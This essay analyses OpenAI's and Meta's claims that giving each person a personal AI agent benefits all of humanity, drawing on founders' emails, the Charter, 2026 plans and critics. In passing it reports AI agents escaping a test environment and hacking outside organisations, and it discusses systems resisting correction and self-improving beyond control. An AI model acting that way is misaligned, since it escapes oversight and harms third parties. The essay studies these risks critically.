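# Individual empowerment as a reading of "benefiting all of humanity" with AI

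## Benefiting everyone by empowering each person: OpenAI's pledge from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The pledge carries some legal weight. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and since a restructuring in October 2025 that nonprofit has overseen a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, keeping the corporation to the mission was a fundamental goal of the restructuring agreements. Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.

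People disagree about what is good for them and for the world, so it is less clear what would count as keeping the pledge. For example, devout and secular families want different things from a school, and cattle farmers and animal-rights campaigners disagree about agriculture. Anyone who means to benefit all of them has to choose among their views or find a way to avoid choosing.

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed both options in an email to Elon Musk on June 24, 2015, some months before the company existed. The email later came out through the lawsuit between the two men and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed to create the first general AI "and use it for individual empowerment". He also proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, under a board made up of Altman, Musk, Bill Gates,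 Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Where the good of the world was not obvious, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

### The empowerment reading and its four supports

The empowerment reading adopts the first half of that email and tries to avoid relying on the second. On this view, AI benefits all of humanity by giving each person more power to pursue their own ends. A person's ends are the goals they have chosen or would endorse, such as talking with a grandmother in Portuguese, as opposed to the means of reaching them, such as taking lessons. The power would come from a personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person. OpenAI calls a very capable one "personal AGI", and Meta, which argues for a similar future, uses the term "personal superintelligence". On this view, nobody has to work out what is good for humanity as a whole, because each person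 decides what is good for their own life.

Four considerations support the reading, all of them familiar from liberal political thought, and OpenAI's leaders draw on each.

One argument is that if thoughtful people disagree about what makes a life go well, any single account that a developer builds into AI for everyone will fail some of them by their own standards. Altman (2026) argues this way for user autonomy in *Our principles*: "The world is diverse and people have different needs." The argument works best for goods that help with almost any goal, and a capable assistant comes closer to that than most things do. But it doesn't cover people who want a world with much less AI, since they gain little from having it.

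People also know their own situations. Someone caring for an ageing parent knows which debts are pressing, what the parent will put up with and which sibling will turn up. A planner would have to collect all this for billions of people, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) uses examples of this kind: a medical bill, a small business and an ageing parent. In each, the person explains the circumstances and chooses the goal, and the agent provides expertise on how to reach it.

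Distrust of paternalism is separate from the argument from knowledge. Paternalism means overriding a competent adult's choice for that adult's own good, and many people think it wrong even when the person overriding the choice is right. The difference matters more as AI improves. An agent that has read its user's mail for ten years may eventually have better information about the user's situation than the user does. The argument from knowledge would then favour letting the agent decide, but the objection to paternalism would still stand. Altman and his co-author Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seem to rely on this objection when they promise systems that help people "do more of what they choose" and reject systems that would replace human judgment about what matters.

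The last reason for empowering individuals is the fear of concentrated power. Whoever decides what is good for humanity, and has AGI to carry out the decision, holds enormous power and may be mistaken or corrupt. In the passage of *Our principles* that Euronews (2026) singled out, Altman describes two futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. The fear of concentrated power is a reason to object even to a benevolent monopolist who served every user's ends faithfully, deferred to what users know about their own lives and never overruled them, because everyone's freedom would depend on the monopolist staying benevolent. Disagreement, local knowledge and distrust of paternalism would give no reason to object in that case.

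### Access and effective power

Suppose two farmers ask the same AI assistant how to raise their yields, and it gives both the same good advice, to dig a well and install drip irrigation. One owns the land and can borrow against it to pay for the work, while the other rents by the season and cannot. They have equal access, meaning both are allowed and able to use the assistant, but very different effective power, meaning what each can bring about with it.

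Altman has come close to conceding the point. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reports on a February 2025 essay in which he wanted "everyone on Earth" to be able to use AGI for their own goals, and floated giving each person a "compute budget", an allotment of the computing power on which AI runs. He also wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity on average, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined". A compute budget would do more than a free account, since computing power limits how much work an agent can do for its user. But it would equalise only an input, so the farmer who rents would have the same budget as the farmer who owns but would still lack a well.

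A person's effective power, meaning what they can bring about with an agent, also depends on what other people use their agents to do. It can shrink even as the person's access grows if others are using theirs to bring about something else.

### How the founders worded it

OpenAI first committed itself to something like the empowerment reading in a sentence that went through several versions in a few days. On December 8, 2015, Musk sent Altman a draft in which the company would spread AI "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that digital intelligence "evolves toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". About an hour later, Altman sent back a version that kept the reference to individual wills but replaced the one to the sum of humanity with a request that AI "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

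Whatever the reason for the cut, it removed a difficult commitment. Pursuing a future that the sum of humanity desires requires a way to combine people's desires, and when those desires conflict, the choice of method decides who gets their way. Making AI an extension of individual wills avoids this problem, at least until two people's wills conflict.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, published the final statement on December 11. They wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and, in the name of liberty, "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), written that day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, reproduces this wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes it from OpenAI's website. The version on OpenAI's site today (OpenAI, 2015) ends the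 sentence at "as possible", without "safely". The original made safety a limit on how widely AI should spread, while the current text has no limit except feasibility. The founders had a safety limit in mind. In an email of November 20, 2015, later published by OpenAI (2024), Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

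In its founding statement, OpenAI wrote of distributing AI itself, but in its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) compared with later ones, it wrote of distributing "AI's benefits". A person can receive those benefits without receiving AI. A patient who takes a cheaper drug that an AI helped to discover, for example, benefits from AI but has no more power to pursue ends of their own choosing than any other healthy person.

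### Dr. Evil and the dispute over openness

At its launch, OpenAI planned to distribute AI widely by giving its work away. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk, and Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes much of the conversation. Altman thought AI would develop best if it was about "individual empowerment and making humans better" and was freely available to everyone. He expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually and said they would be open source. Musk preferred many AIs to a few and liked the idea of tying them to individual human will. Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used the technology.

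Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that humanity already restrains its Dr. Evils because most people are good and act together against the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought it much more dangerous to have one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it. Brockman was more careful in answers he drafted for a *Wired* fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but he did not claim to have all the answers. In this balance-of-power argument, wide distribution is the safeguard because people with comparable AI check one another.

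The argument strongly supports the empowerment reading because it implies that what OpenAI wanted to give people would also keep them safe. But it requires more than a well-meaning majority. The agents must be roughly equal, as Brockman saw, defenders must be able to stop the attacks that others can launch, and the agents must do what their users want.

Alexander, writing six days after the launch, thought that OpenAI had taken the last of these for granted. He began with a parable in which a group of worried elites in 1920 sets out to prevent any one nation from monopolising the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T, and that destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a small mistake. They post the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The disaster doesn't require anyone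 to be evil, because the risk of an accident grows with the number of people who have the bomb.

His main argument is about a race rather than Dr. Evil. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first, can save time by skipping the tests. Dr. Good can therefore win only with a head start, which might exist if the best researchers all joined the careful side. Publishing the research removes that head start, and the most careless person in the world then determines how fast everyone else must work to keep up.

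How bad this is depends on two further claims. Alexander, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. There would then be no period in which everybody had comparable AI, and so no balance of power. He also pointed to the control problem. Levy asked and Altman answered as if whoever has a superintelligence can use it. Google's map software still occasionally directed people over cliffs after years of refinement, and although Google could patch that software, a system more capable than its makers might prevent them from patching it. Alexander suggested that if a Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy".

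He then argued that openness would do little good whether AI advanced slowly or quickly. If AI advances slowly and stays controllable, governments already know how to deal with a company that grows too strong, as they showed when they threatened to break up Microsoft. If AI could instead make its owner stronger than the US military before anyone noticed, progress would have to be very fast. Dr. Evil would then be a real worry, and giving him the research would be a serious mistake.

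The slow half of this dilemma is weaker because it relies on government as the check, which doesn't address the fear that a government will be the one to concentrate power. Alexander also dismissed the worry that rich people would get premium versions of AI, because it matters little next to the possible destruction of the human race. That ranking of harms is hard to dispute, but premium versions are a serious problem for the empowerment reading, since the balance-of-power argument only works among people whose AI is comparable. Alexander granted that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" if AI improves slowly and people can adjust it as it does.

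OpenAI's founders answered the essay in private. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to it. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted the essay's main point, writing that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it came closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." In March 2024 OpenAI published the exchange as evidence that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

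The concession protected OpenAI against Alexander's race, but it also changed what empowerment could mean. In the Levy interview, users would have fully held the technology themselves, whereas in Sutskever's email they benefit from it while someone else keeps the science. People with accounts at one company may be equal to one another, but they are not equal to the company, so the balance-of-power argument, as Altman gave it, does not apply to the company itself.

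Alexander has since softened his position. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and others had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who obtained it run their own frontier laboratory. They did not yet know how much would depend on computing power and training. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but most of those who do cannot develop it much further. He still expects criminals to misuse such models and doubts that free release will last, but he says he is neutral on banning it. His reason, which is close to the core of the empowerment reading, is that only an open-weight model can truly be the user's property, out of reach of the developer's guidelines. He thinks this could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

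### The Charter's duty to humanity

In 2018 OpenAI made its less open position public, announcing in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The Charter does not mention the individual wills of 2015. OpenAI instead promises to distribute benefits broadly. It also commits to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and it says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity.

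A fiduciary must act in another's interests, as a trustee does for a child, and the trustee normally has to judge what those interests are. That makes the Charter rather different from the founding statement, and closer to the board of five than to individual empowerment.

One clause moves further away from the idea of a world with many AIs. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a sensible response to the race Alexander described, because it removes a reason to skip the tests. But it would also leave fewer independent projects when, according to the balance-of-power argument, the world would most need several.

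### A personal AGI for everyone on Earth

OpenAI returned to the language of 2015 in 2026. *Our principles*, which Altman published on April 26, has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under empowerment, he writes that AI can help everyone achieve their goals and "pursue their dreams", and that society as a whole will benefit. OpenAI (2026) restated the mission and the principles in a policy agenda on June 3. Altman and Pachocki's plan followed five days later. Its title is "Built for broad benefit: our plan" on OpenAI's page, but "Built to benefit everyone: our plan" in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*.

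Altman and Pachocki set three goals for OpenAI. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, and they think that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. The second is to speed up the economy while working to share the gains widely. The third is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which each person can use to benefit however they choose.

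Altman and Pachocki explain the last goal by comparing AI to electricity. In the 1920s, people in a rural American town hauled water, washed clothes by hand and went to bed early. Power lines then brought pumps, refrigerators and radio. The comparison allows for the gap between access and effective power, since the benefits "reached people unevenly" and a power line does little for a household without appliances. They therefore call frontier capability only part of the job, and say the larger part is making tools that people can use. The comparison is less helpful on conflict. One family's refrigerator seldom worked against the interests of the family next door, whereas a personal agent may spend much of its time dealing with people who want something different from what its user wants.

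Altman and Pachocki want power "broadly distributed", but they do not promise that anyone's personal AGI will match the automated researcher OpenAI uses to build its next systems. If the gap between them is small, the plan resembles the world of many AIs that Altman described to Levy. If it is large, OpenAI could still hold the important power even if everybody on Earth had a personal AGI.

Taken together, the 2026 texts contain at least four promises.

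| Promise | Wording | What a person would get |
|---|---|---|
| Access | General AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" (Altman) | A system they are allowed and able to use |
| Autonomy in use | "very broad latitude in how they use our services" (Altman) | Freedom to choose what to use it for |
| A share in prosperity | "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates" (Altman and Pachocki) | Income or cheaper goods, with or without an agent |
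| Democratic decisions | Key decisions made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles" (Altman) | A say in rules that bind everyone |

OpenAI could keep any one of these promises and break the others. Everyone might have access to an assistant but lack autonomy because it refuses whatever its developer dislikes. The owner of an open-weight model has autonomy, but no practical access if they cannot afford the hardware to run it. A single company might run most of the economy and pay every citizen a generous dividend, so that people shared in the prosperity but had no control over the economy. Altman does not expect access alone to spread the gains, since he adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models".

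Autonomy and democracy can conflict. A majority may vote to forbid something that a minority badly wants to do with its AI agents. The vote then has to settle the kind of disagreement about what is good that the empowerment reading was meant to avoid. Yet some decisions can't be left to each individual. Altman and Pachocki would like an international organisation to be able to slow frontier development when safety requires it. The pace of that development can't vary from person to person, so someone has to set it for everyone.

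### The stated exceptions

Altman qualifies the promise of autonomy in the same passage where he makes it. He says OpenAI has a responsibility to minimise harm, including catastrophic harm, "local harms" and "potential corrosive societal effects". When uncertain, it will err on the side of caution, then relax its constraints as evidence comes in.

Preventing catastrophe fits the empowerment reading fairly well, since hardly any liberal thinks that respecting people's ends includes helping one person kill others. Preventing corrosive effects on society is harder to reconcile with it. To judge that a practice corrodes society, OpenAI needs some idea of what a healthy society looks like, which people disagree about deeply. Empowerment was meant to let OpenAI avoid that kind of judgment.

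The other exception concerns resilience, which Altman and Pachocki describe as society's capacity to anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Altman's examples are defences against engineered pathogens and the use of AI to secure critical software. Altman and Pachocki compare these with the measures that made cars tolerable: seatbelts, traffic laws, crash tests and, notably, driving licences, which determine who may drive at all.

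Under adaptability, Altman writes that he can imagine periods in which OpenAI will have "to trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The Decoder read the whole principle as OpenAI explicitly reserving the right to change course. The possibility of such a trade is at odds with the older argument. In 2015 Altman told Levy that wide distribution would provide the protection, and in June 2026 he and Pachocki again called a broad distribution of power the safer future. If that were always true, there would be nothing to trade, so Altman accepts that at some level of capability, giving everyone more power may leave everyone less safe. He doesn't say what that level is, and OpenAI would be the one making the trade. He does promise to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change.

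## Meta's argument that superintelligence for everyone keeps everyone safe

Altman accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks that empowerment itself will keep people safe. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, he promised everyone an AI that would help them reach their own goals, and contrasted this with a future in which centrally directed AI does all the valuable work and people live on a dole.

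He made the full argument a year later, on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Zuckerberg goes through the main fears about AI, including job losses, misuse by criminals, government tyranny and the loss of human control over AI itself. In his view, most people who worry about these things hope to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, given enough time. He thinks that hope is mistaken, and that each danger is really about who has power over whom. His argument has four steps:

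1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can be benevolent to everyone.
2. An AI is aligned when it serves the goals of the person using it, even if the company that built it has different values.
3. People with such agents compete with and check one another, and they also check businesses and governments.
4. The best way to keep everyone safe is therefore to give everyone superintelligence.

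The claim about conflicting values is plausible, and Altman argues from disagreement in much the same way. But people's interests still conflict when everyone has an agent. If two neighbours want the same strip of land, one of them would be disappointed whether a single superintelligent judge decided the case or two superintelligent lawyers fought it out in court. With wide distribution, a contest settles the matter instead of a central authority. That may well be an improvement, but it depends on how the contests turn out.

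Zuckerberg also uses the word "alignment" in an unusual way. It normally means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what humans want, without specifying which humans. He thinks most labs use it to enforce one set of values on everybody, and he wants agents to share each user's values instead, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Such an agent is good for its user, but it could be good or bad for bystanders, the people it affects but doesn't serve, depending on what the user wants. A swindler's agent could be perfectly aligned in this sense. So almost all the safety in the argument has to come from people checking one another.

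### The case against concentrated power

Zuckerberg's most convincing point is that hoping for an absolute power to provide benevolently for humanity "has not led to safe or positive outcomes". There is good reason to expect superintelligence to make that record worse. Even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. Someone whose AI could do all these people's work would no longer need their cooperation, and would have much less reason to care whether they were content.

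Such a takeover could happen without anyone planning it. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario, when it comes to control over AI, is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons. If a lab withholds a model because it is dangerous, only that lab can use it, and outsiders cannot examine the model to check whether the reason was good. The lab can then use the model to build a stronger one, which it has even more reason to withhold. Even if everyone involved is sincere at each stage, a few hundred people could end up more powerful than any elected government.

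Concentration also makes mistakes harder to correct. When there are many developers, users can leave one that misjudges what they need, and the others can show what went wrong. The mistakes of a single institution directing the only superintelligence would affect everyone, and no one outside it would have comparable means of finding them. Limiting how ordinary people use AI doesn't solve this, because the institution that enforces the limits keeps the full capability.

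Several of Zuckerberg's critics agree with him that concentrated AI power is dangerous. The technology journalist Casey Newton calls it "terrifying" in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a hostile column in Platformer. They dispute his remedy. The argument shows that nobody should have overwhelming power, but there are other ways to aim for that, such as outside supervision of several competing labs, or an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence for now. Zuckerberg compares his proposal to the checks and balances of democratic government, but giving everyone a comparable weapon is a different kind of check. A constitution divides power among a small number of institutions with defined duties, and a court with no army can overrule a president because officials obey its rulings.

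### Three thought experiments and four premises

Zuckerberg gives three thought experiments to show that empowered people would keep one another in check. In each, he compares a world in which one party has superintelligence with a world in which everyone has it.

One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money. One person with superintelligent cybersecurity skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had them, people would use them to make every system more secure. One business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would prosper.

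He is surely right that it would be bad for only one party to have superintelligence. His optimism about everyone having it depends on four premises, which he doesn't identify as premises: people's agents are comparably capable, equal capability favours innocent people and defenders, rivalry is productive, and each agent serves its user rather than its provider.

The thought experiment leaves out the case in which both litigants have superintelligent lawyers but one lawyer is much better than the other. That case resembles the present, in which both sides often have a lawyer and one side's is better. Zuckerberg himself gives a reason to think that small differences would matter. Discussing competition between labs, he writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

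A simple model of a lawsuit shows why equality might help the innocent. Suppose the side in the right does x units of legal work, its opponent does y, and the side in the right wins with probability px/(px + (1 − p)y), where p is the strength of its case. If p is 0.8 and both sides do the same amount of work, the side in the right wins 80% of the time. If the opponent does four times as much, that falls to 50%, and at sixteen times as much it falls to 20%. When the two sides' legal work is equal, the odds depend only on the strength of the case. This is the best case for Zuckerberg's conclusion, but it assumes that p stays the same as lawyers improve, and a superintelligent lawyer might be exceptionally good at making a weak case look strong.

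In security, equal skill could favour the attacker, who needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have the advantage, because they can use the same AI to find and repair flaws, and because he thinks superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". Even if he is right about the long run, defenders have to withstand attacks until then and install the repairs.

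The lawsuit model also shows how rivalry can waste effort. If both sides do ten times as much legal work, the side in the right still wins 80% of the time. Competition between businesses is usually less wasteful, because customers get cheaper or better products. But many things people want are positional goods, whose value to one person depends on having more of them than others do. If everyone in a city has an agent that applies for each vacant flat within seconds, the city has no more flats than before. A renter who switches their agent off will do worse, so everyone has to keep theirs running.

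The argument depends on the superintelligent lawyer working for the client. Human lawyers normally can't represent both sides of a case. A company that supplies agents to billions of people would supply them to both sides of many disputes, and would itself be a party to some of them. For example, a parent who wanted to sue Meta might ask Meta's agent whether to do it.

### Where Zuckerberg departs from equality

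Under Zuckerberg's proposal, some people would get more superintelligence than others. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people, and those who want more computing power will bid for it in a "dynamic auction". He says the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

But people's bids depend on their wealth as well as on how much they value something. A tenant facing eviction may want an extra hour of an agent's legal work more than anything else that month, and still lose the auction to a landlord with 200 flats who can easily afford it. The auction would then bring back the imbalance that the superintelligent lawyer was supposed to remove. The best defence of the auction is that extra compute may not help much. If the free agent already finds every good argument in an eviction case, the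 landlord gains little by paying for more. How much extra compute helps will vary from one kind of dispute to another.

Zuckerberg departs further from equality when he discusses crime and terrorism. He points out that free societies let people have tools they could misuse, but give the police and the military more weapons and intelligence. He likewise wants defenders to always have "a greater balance of power and resources" than attackers, including more compute and sometimes more advanced models. Labs would give the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help it secure critical systems, and the government might have "some period of advantage" before the public gets access.

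This is a sensible policy, and it resembles how states work now. But it relies on the authorities having superior capability, whereas the cybersecurity thought experiment relied on everyone having the same capability. That superiority also makes it harder to prevent government tyranny, which is another of his aims. He acknowledges a constant tension between freedom and a government strong enough to keep people safe, and proposes that people have private agents whose contents no company or government can see. Privacy would help, but citizens' agents alone could not hold back a government with more compute and earlier access to new models, so citizens would still depend on courts and elections.

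Zuckerberg's largest exception is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system works on making itself more capable. He says that any lab that doesn't let its AI direct a lot of compute towards improving itself will fall behind. But he also says that if such a system learned to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, it could outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's compute and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". Competition between labs, which ought to be part of the safeguard, pushes them towards this outcome.

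Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing the "significant majority" to people's own goals. That split isn't enough by itself to stop a self-improving system from outweighing everyone else. If the system has a share s of the world's compute and gets m times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does, it outweighs them when ms > 1 − s, or s > 1/(m + 1). With Zuckerberg's figure of 100 for m, that threshold is slightly less than 1% of the world's compute. If labs gave the system 10% and people 90%, the system would have about eleven times as much intelligence as everyone else combined.

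The remedy could work if the labs immediately passed each improvement on to everyone's agents, because people would then have nine times as much intelligence as the system. But a lab that did this would give up the advantage that made self-improvement worth pursuing, and Zuckerberg's remark about two months suggests that even a short delay would matter.

He adds that labs should watch the objectives of self-improving systems closely and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He was less supportive of coordination in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic, proposed that companies and countries slow AI development together. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg answered that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training required.

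### Would adoption by billions show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, and won't adopt one they don't trust. So if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, he concludes, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This follows if people adopt only agents that serve their interests, but it is doubtful whether they are so selective.

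The argument has some merit, because anyone whose agent empties a bank account or sends private photographs to an employer will stop using it and tell others why. Zuckerberg argued in a September 15 post that labs therefore have a strong incentive to align their models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Fortune). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its personal agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without waiting for other companies to do the same. He also cited the threat of lawsuits and called for more independent evaluators, which suggests that he doesn't rely on customers alone to keep labs careful.

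Customers are good at punishing failures that they notice quickly and can blame on the product, but many failures are hard to notice or to trace to the product. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. If an agent like this always chose a slightly more expensive shop because the shop paid the agent's provider a commission, few users would find out. People also keep using products that they believe are bad for them, out of habit or because their friends use them.

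Meta's own history may count against its argument. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, but *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed the services to be addictive to children. A settlement doesn't prove the claims, but if they are even partly true, a product can be very popular and still work against the interests of many people who use it.

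Some failures also don't show up in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website. ChatGPT was already one of the most popular AI products in the world, but nobody could have predicted this from its popularity, because the agents were doing something that most customers never ask for. An AI with aims of its own would also have good reason to please its users while it depended on them.

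Even if Zuckerberg's inference from adoption is correct, it covers less than his argument needs. Users can judge whether an agent serves them, but they have little reason to stop using one that does so by harming other people. And the self-improving systems he is most worried about would work inside the labs, where the public couldn't adopt or reject them.

### Power among users and power over the provider

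Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, replied to the essay on the day it appeared. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel shares Zuckerberg's goal but thinks that a balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system. He argues that if everyone's superintelligence runs on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licences, Meta keeps the power even though it distributes access. Goertzel compares this to "home ownership in a company town". He also notes that Zuckerberg makes exceptions to "everyone" by supporting export controls and early access for American security agencies.

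OpenAI's plan developed the same weakness once its founders decided that they did not need to share the science. Zuckerberg's argument is open to the objection because it assumes that agents serve their users and not their provider, yet Meta would set the prices, train the models and be able to close accounts.

Zuckerberg could reply in three ways. One is that people can own some of the technology outright. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that runs on a personal computer, on the day of the essay. Meta cannot control a downloaded copy, so this reply does answer Goertzel in the case of Glimmer. But a model small enough for a personal computer is unlikely to match what Meta can run in a data centre, and Zuckerberg promises to release only "some" models this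 way.

Another reply is that in the private mode, even Meta could not see a user's information. This would protect people from surveillance, but it would not help them find out whether Meta had trained the agent to favour Meta, since training shapes what an agent recommends even if no one reads the conversation.

Zuckerberg could also say that rival companies restrain Meta, and he wants several frontier labs whose models have different values. This may be the best reply, provided that people can move to a competitor without losing years of accumulated context. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, whom Chan and Ortutay quote, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important and hopes for as much competition as possible. Lane adds that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. Competition between labs does less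 to limit the power of the companies that own the hardware. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute, so a user who leaves one of them may well rent from another.

Zuckerberg accepts some limits on his own authority. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release meets them. But this check is internal to Meta and covers only the safety of releases, and users do not choose the directors.

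In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt raise a similar worry about Southeast Asia, where they expect Meta to gain power by becoming the route through which people and governments reach AI. They also question whether access will be close to equal. Singapore's government is among the best prepared in the world for AI, while other countries in the region lack reliable electricity, connections, data centres or digital skills. An assistant that handles a region's languages and customs poorly is less useful to people there, even at the same price. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries in much the same terms he now uses for AI. Trajano and Luyt recall that United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. They say that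 a platform which expands quickly with poor moderation lets such harms grow, but not that subsidised access caused the violence there.

Spreading AI further and faster is a natural response to unequal access, and it answers the complaint that poorer countries will miss the benefits. Free versions would help people who have phones but little money, and developers in the region could adapt open models to local languages. But this doesn't show that wide distribution keeps people safe. That claim requires people to have comparable agents, and as long as the gap lasted, people with weak agents would be living alongside people with strong ones. Those with weak agents might then be worse off than if nobody had an agent.

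### Control over people and control over AI

In Platformer, Newton mainly objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of how to distribute power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cites recent cases in which AI models hacked outside organisations during routine tests. He finds it hard to conclude from these cases that labs should improve the models faster and hand them to more people at once. He also says that Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his approach would handle a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from it, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological weapons, suggests controls on dangerous materials, and says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, which is a reasonable way to deal with harms that start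 small.

In Zuckerberg's defence, who controls AI would still matter even if the technical problem of controlling it were solved. If a lab could perfectly control a superintelligence and kept it to itself, everyone else would be at the lab's mercy. But giving people agents that nobody can control doesn't give those people power. Alexander made this objection to OpenAI in 2015, and it applies to Zuckerberg too, unless the agents would restrain one another.

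Zuckerberg hopes for some restraint of that kind from many different agents checking and competing with each other. This would only work if the agents failed in different ways. If hundreds of millions of agents ran on the same model, they would share its flaws, and an agent that went wrong would find many others that had gone wrong in the same way. Having several independent labs would help more than adding billions of users.

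Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone could control superintelligence, however many labs there were. After models from several companies, including Meta, had hacked other organisations, he asked what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something far smarter and faster than people. He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer development towards controllable tools, which he says would bring individual flourishing and scientific breakthroughs. He thinks AI can empower individuals only below a certain level of capability, above which it replaces people.

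Zuckerberg's strongest argument against a pause is that somebody would have to enforce it. If the United States paused alone, he thinks, less democratic countries would take the lead, and he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk. A pause that covered every country would need an authority strong enough to inspect data centres and stop companies and states from training new models, which would itself concentrate power. That power would be more limited than the one he fears most, because an authority that stopped everyone, including itself, from building superintelligence could abuse its inspections but would have no superintelligence to use against anybody.

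## Sen's liberal paradox: when people's ends concern one another

Altman and Zuckerberg both want each person to run their own life with the help of an agent, so that nobody has to rank outcomes for society as a whole. But people often have ends that concern other people's lives. A father wants his adult son to go back to church, and a woman doesn't want the house opposite hers painted purple. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that if people can have ends like these, no rule can always let them decide their own private affairs and also give them what they unanimously prefer.

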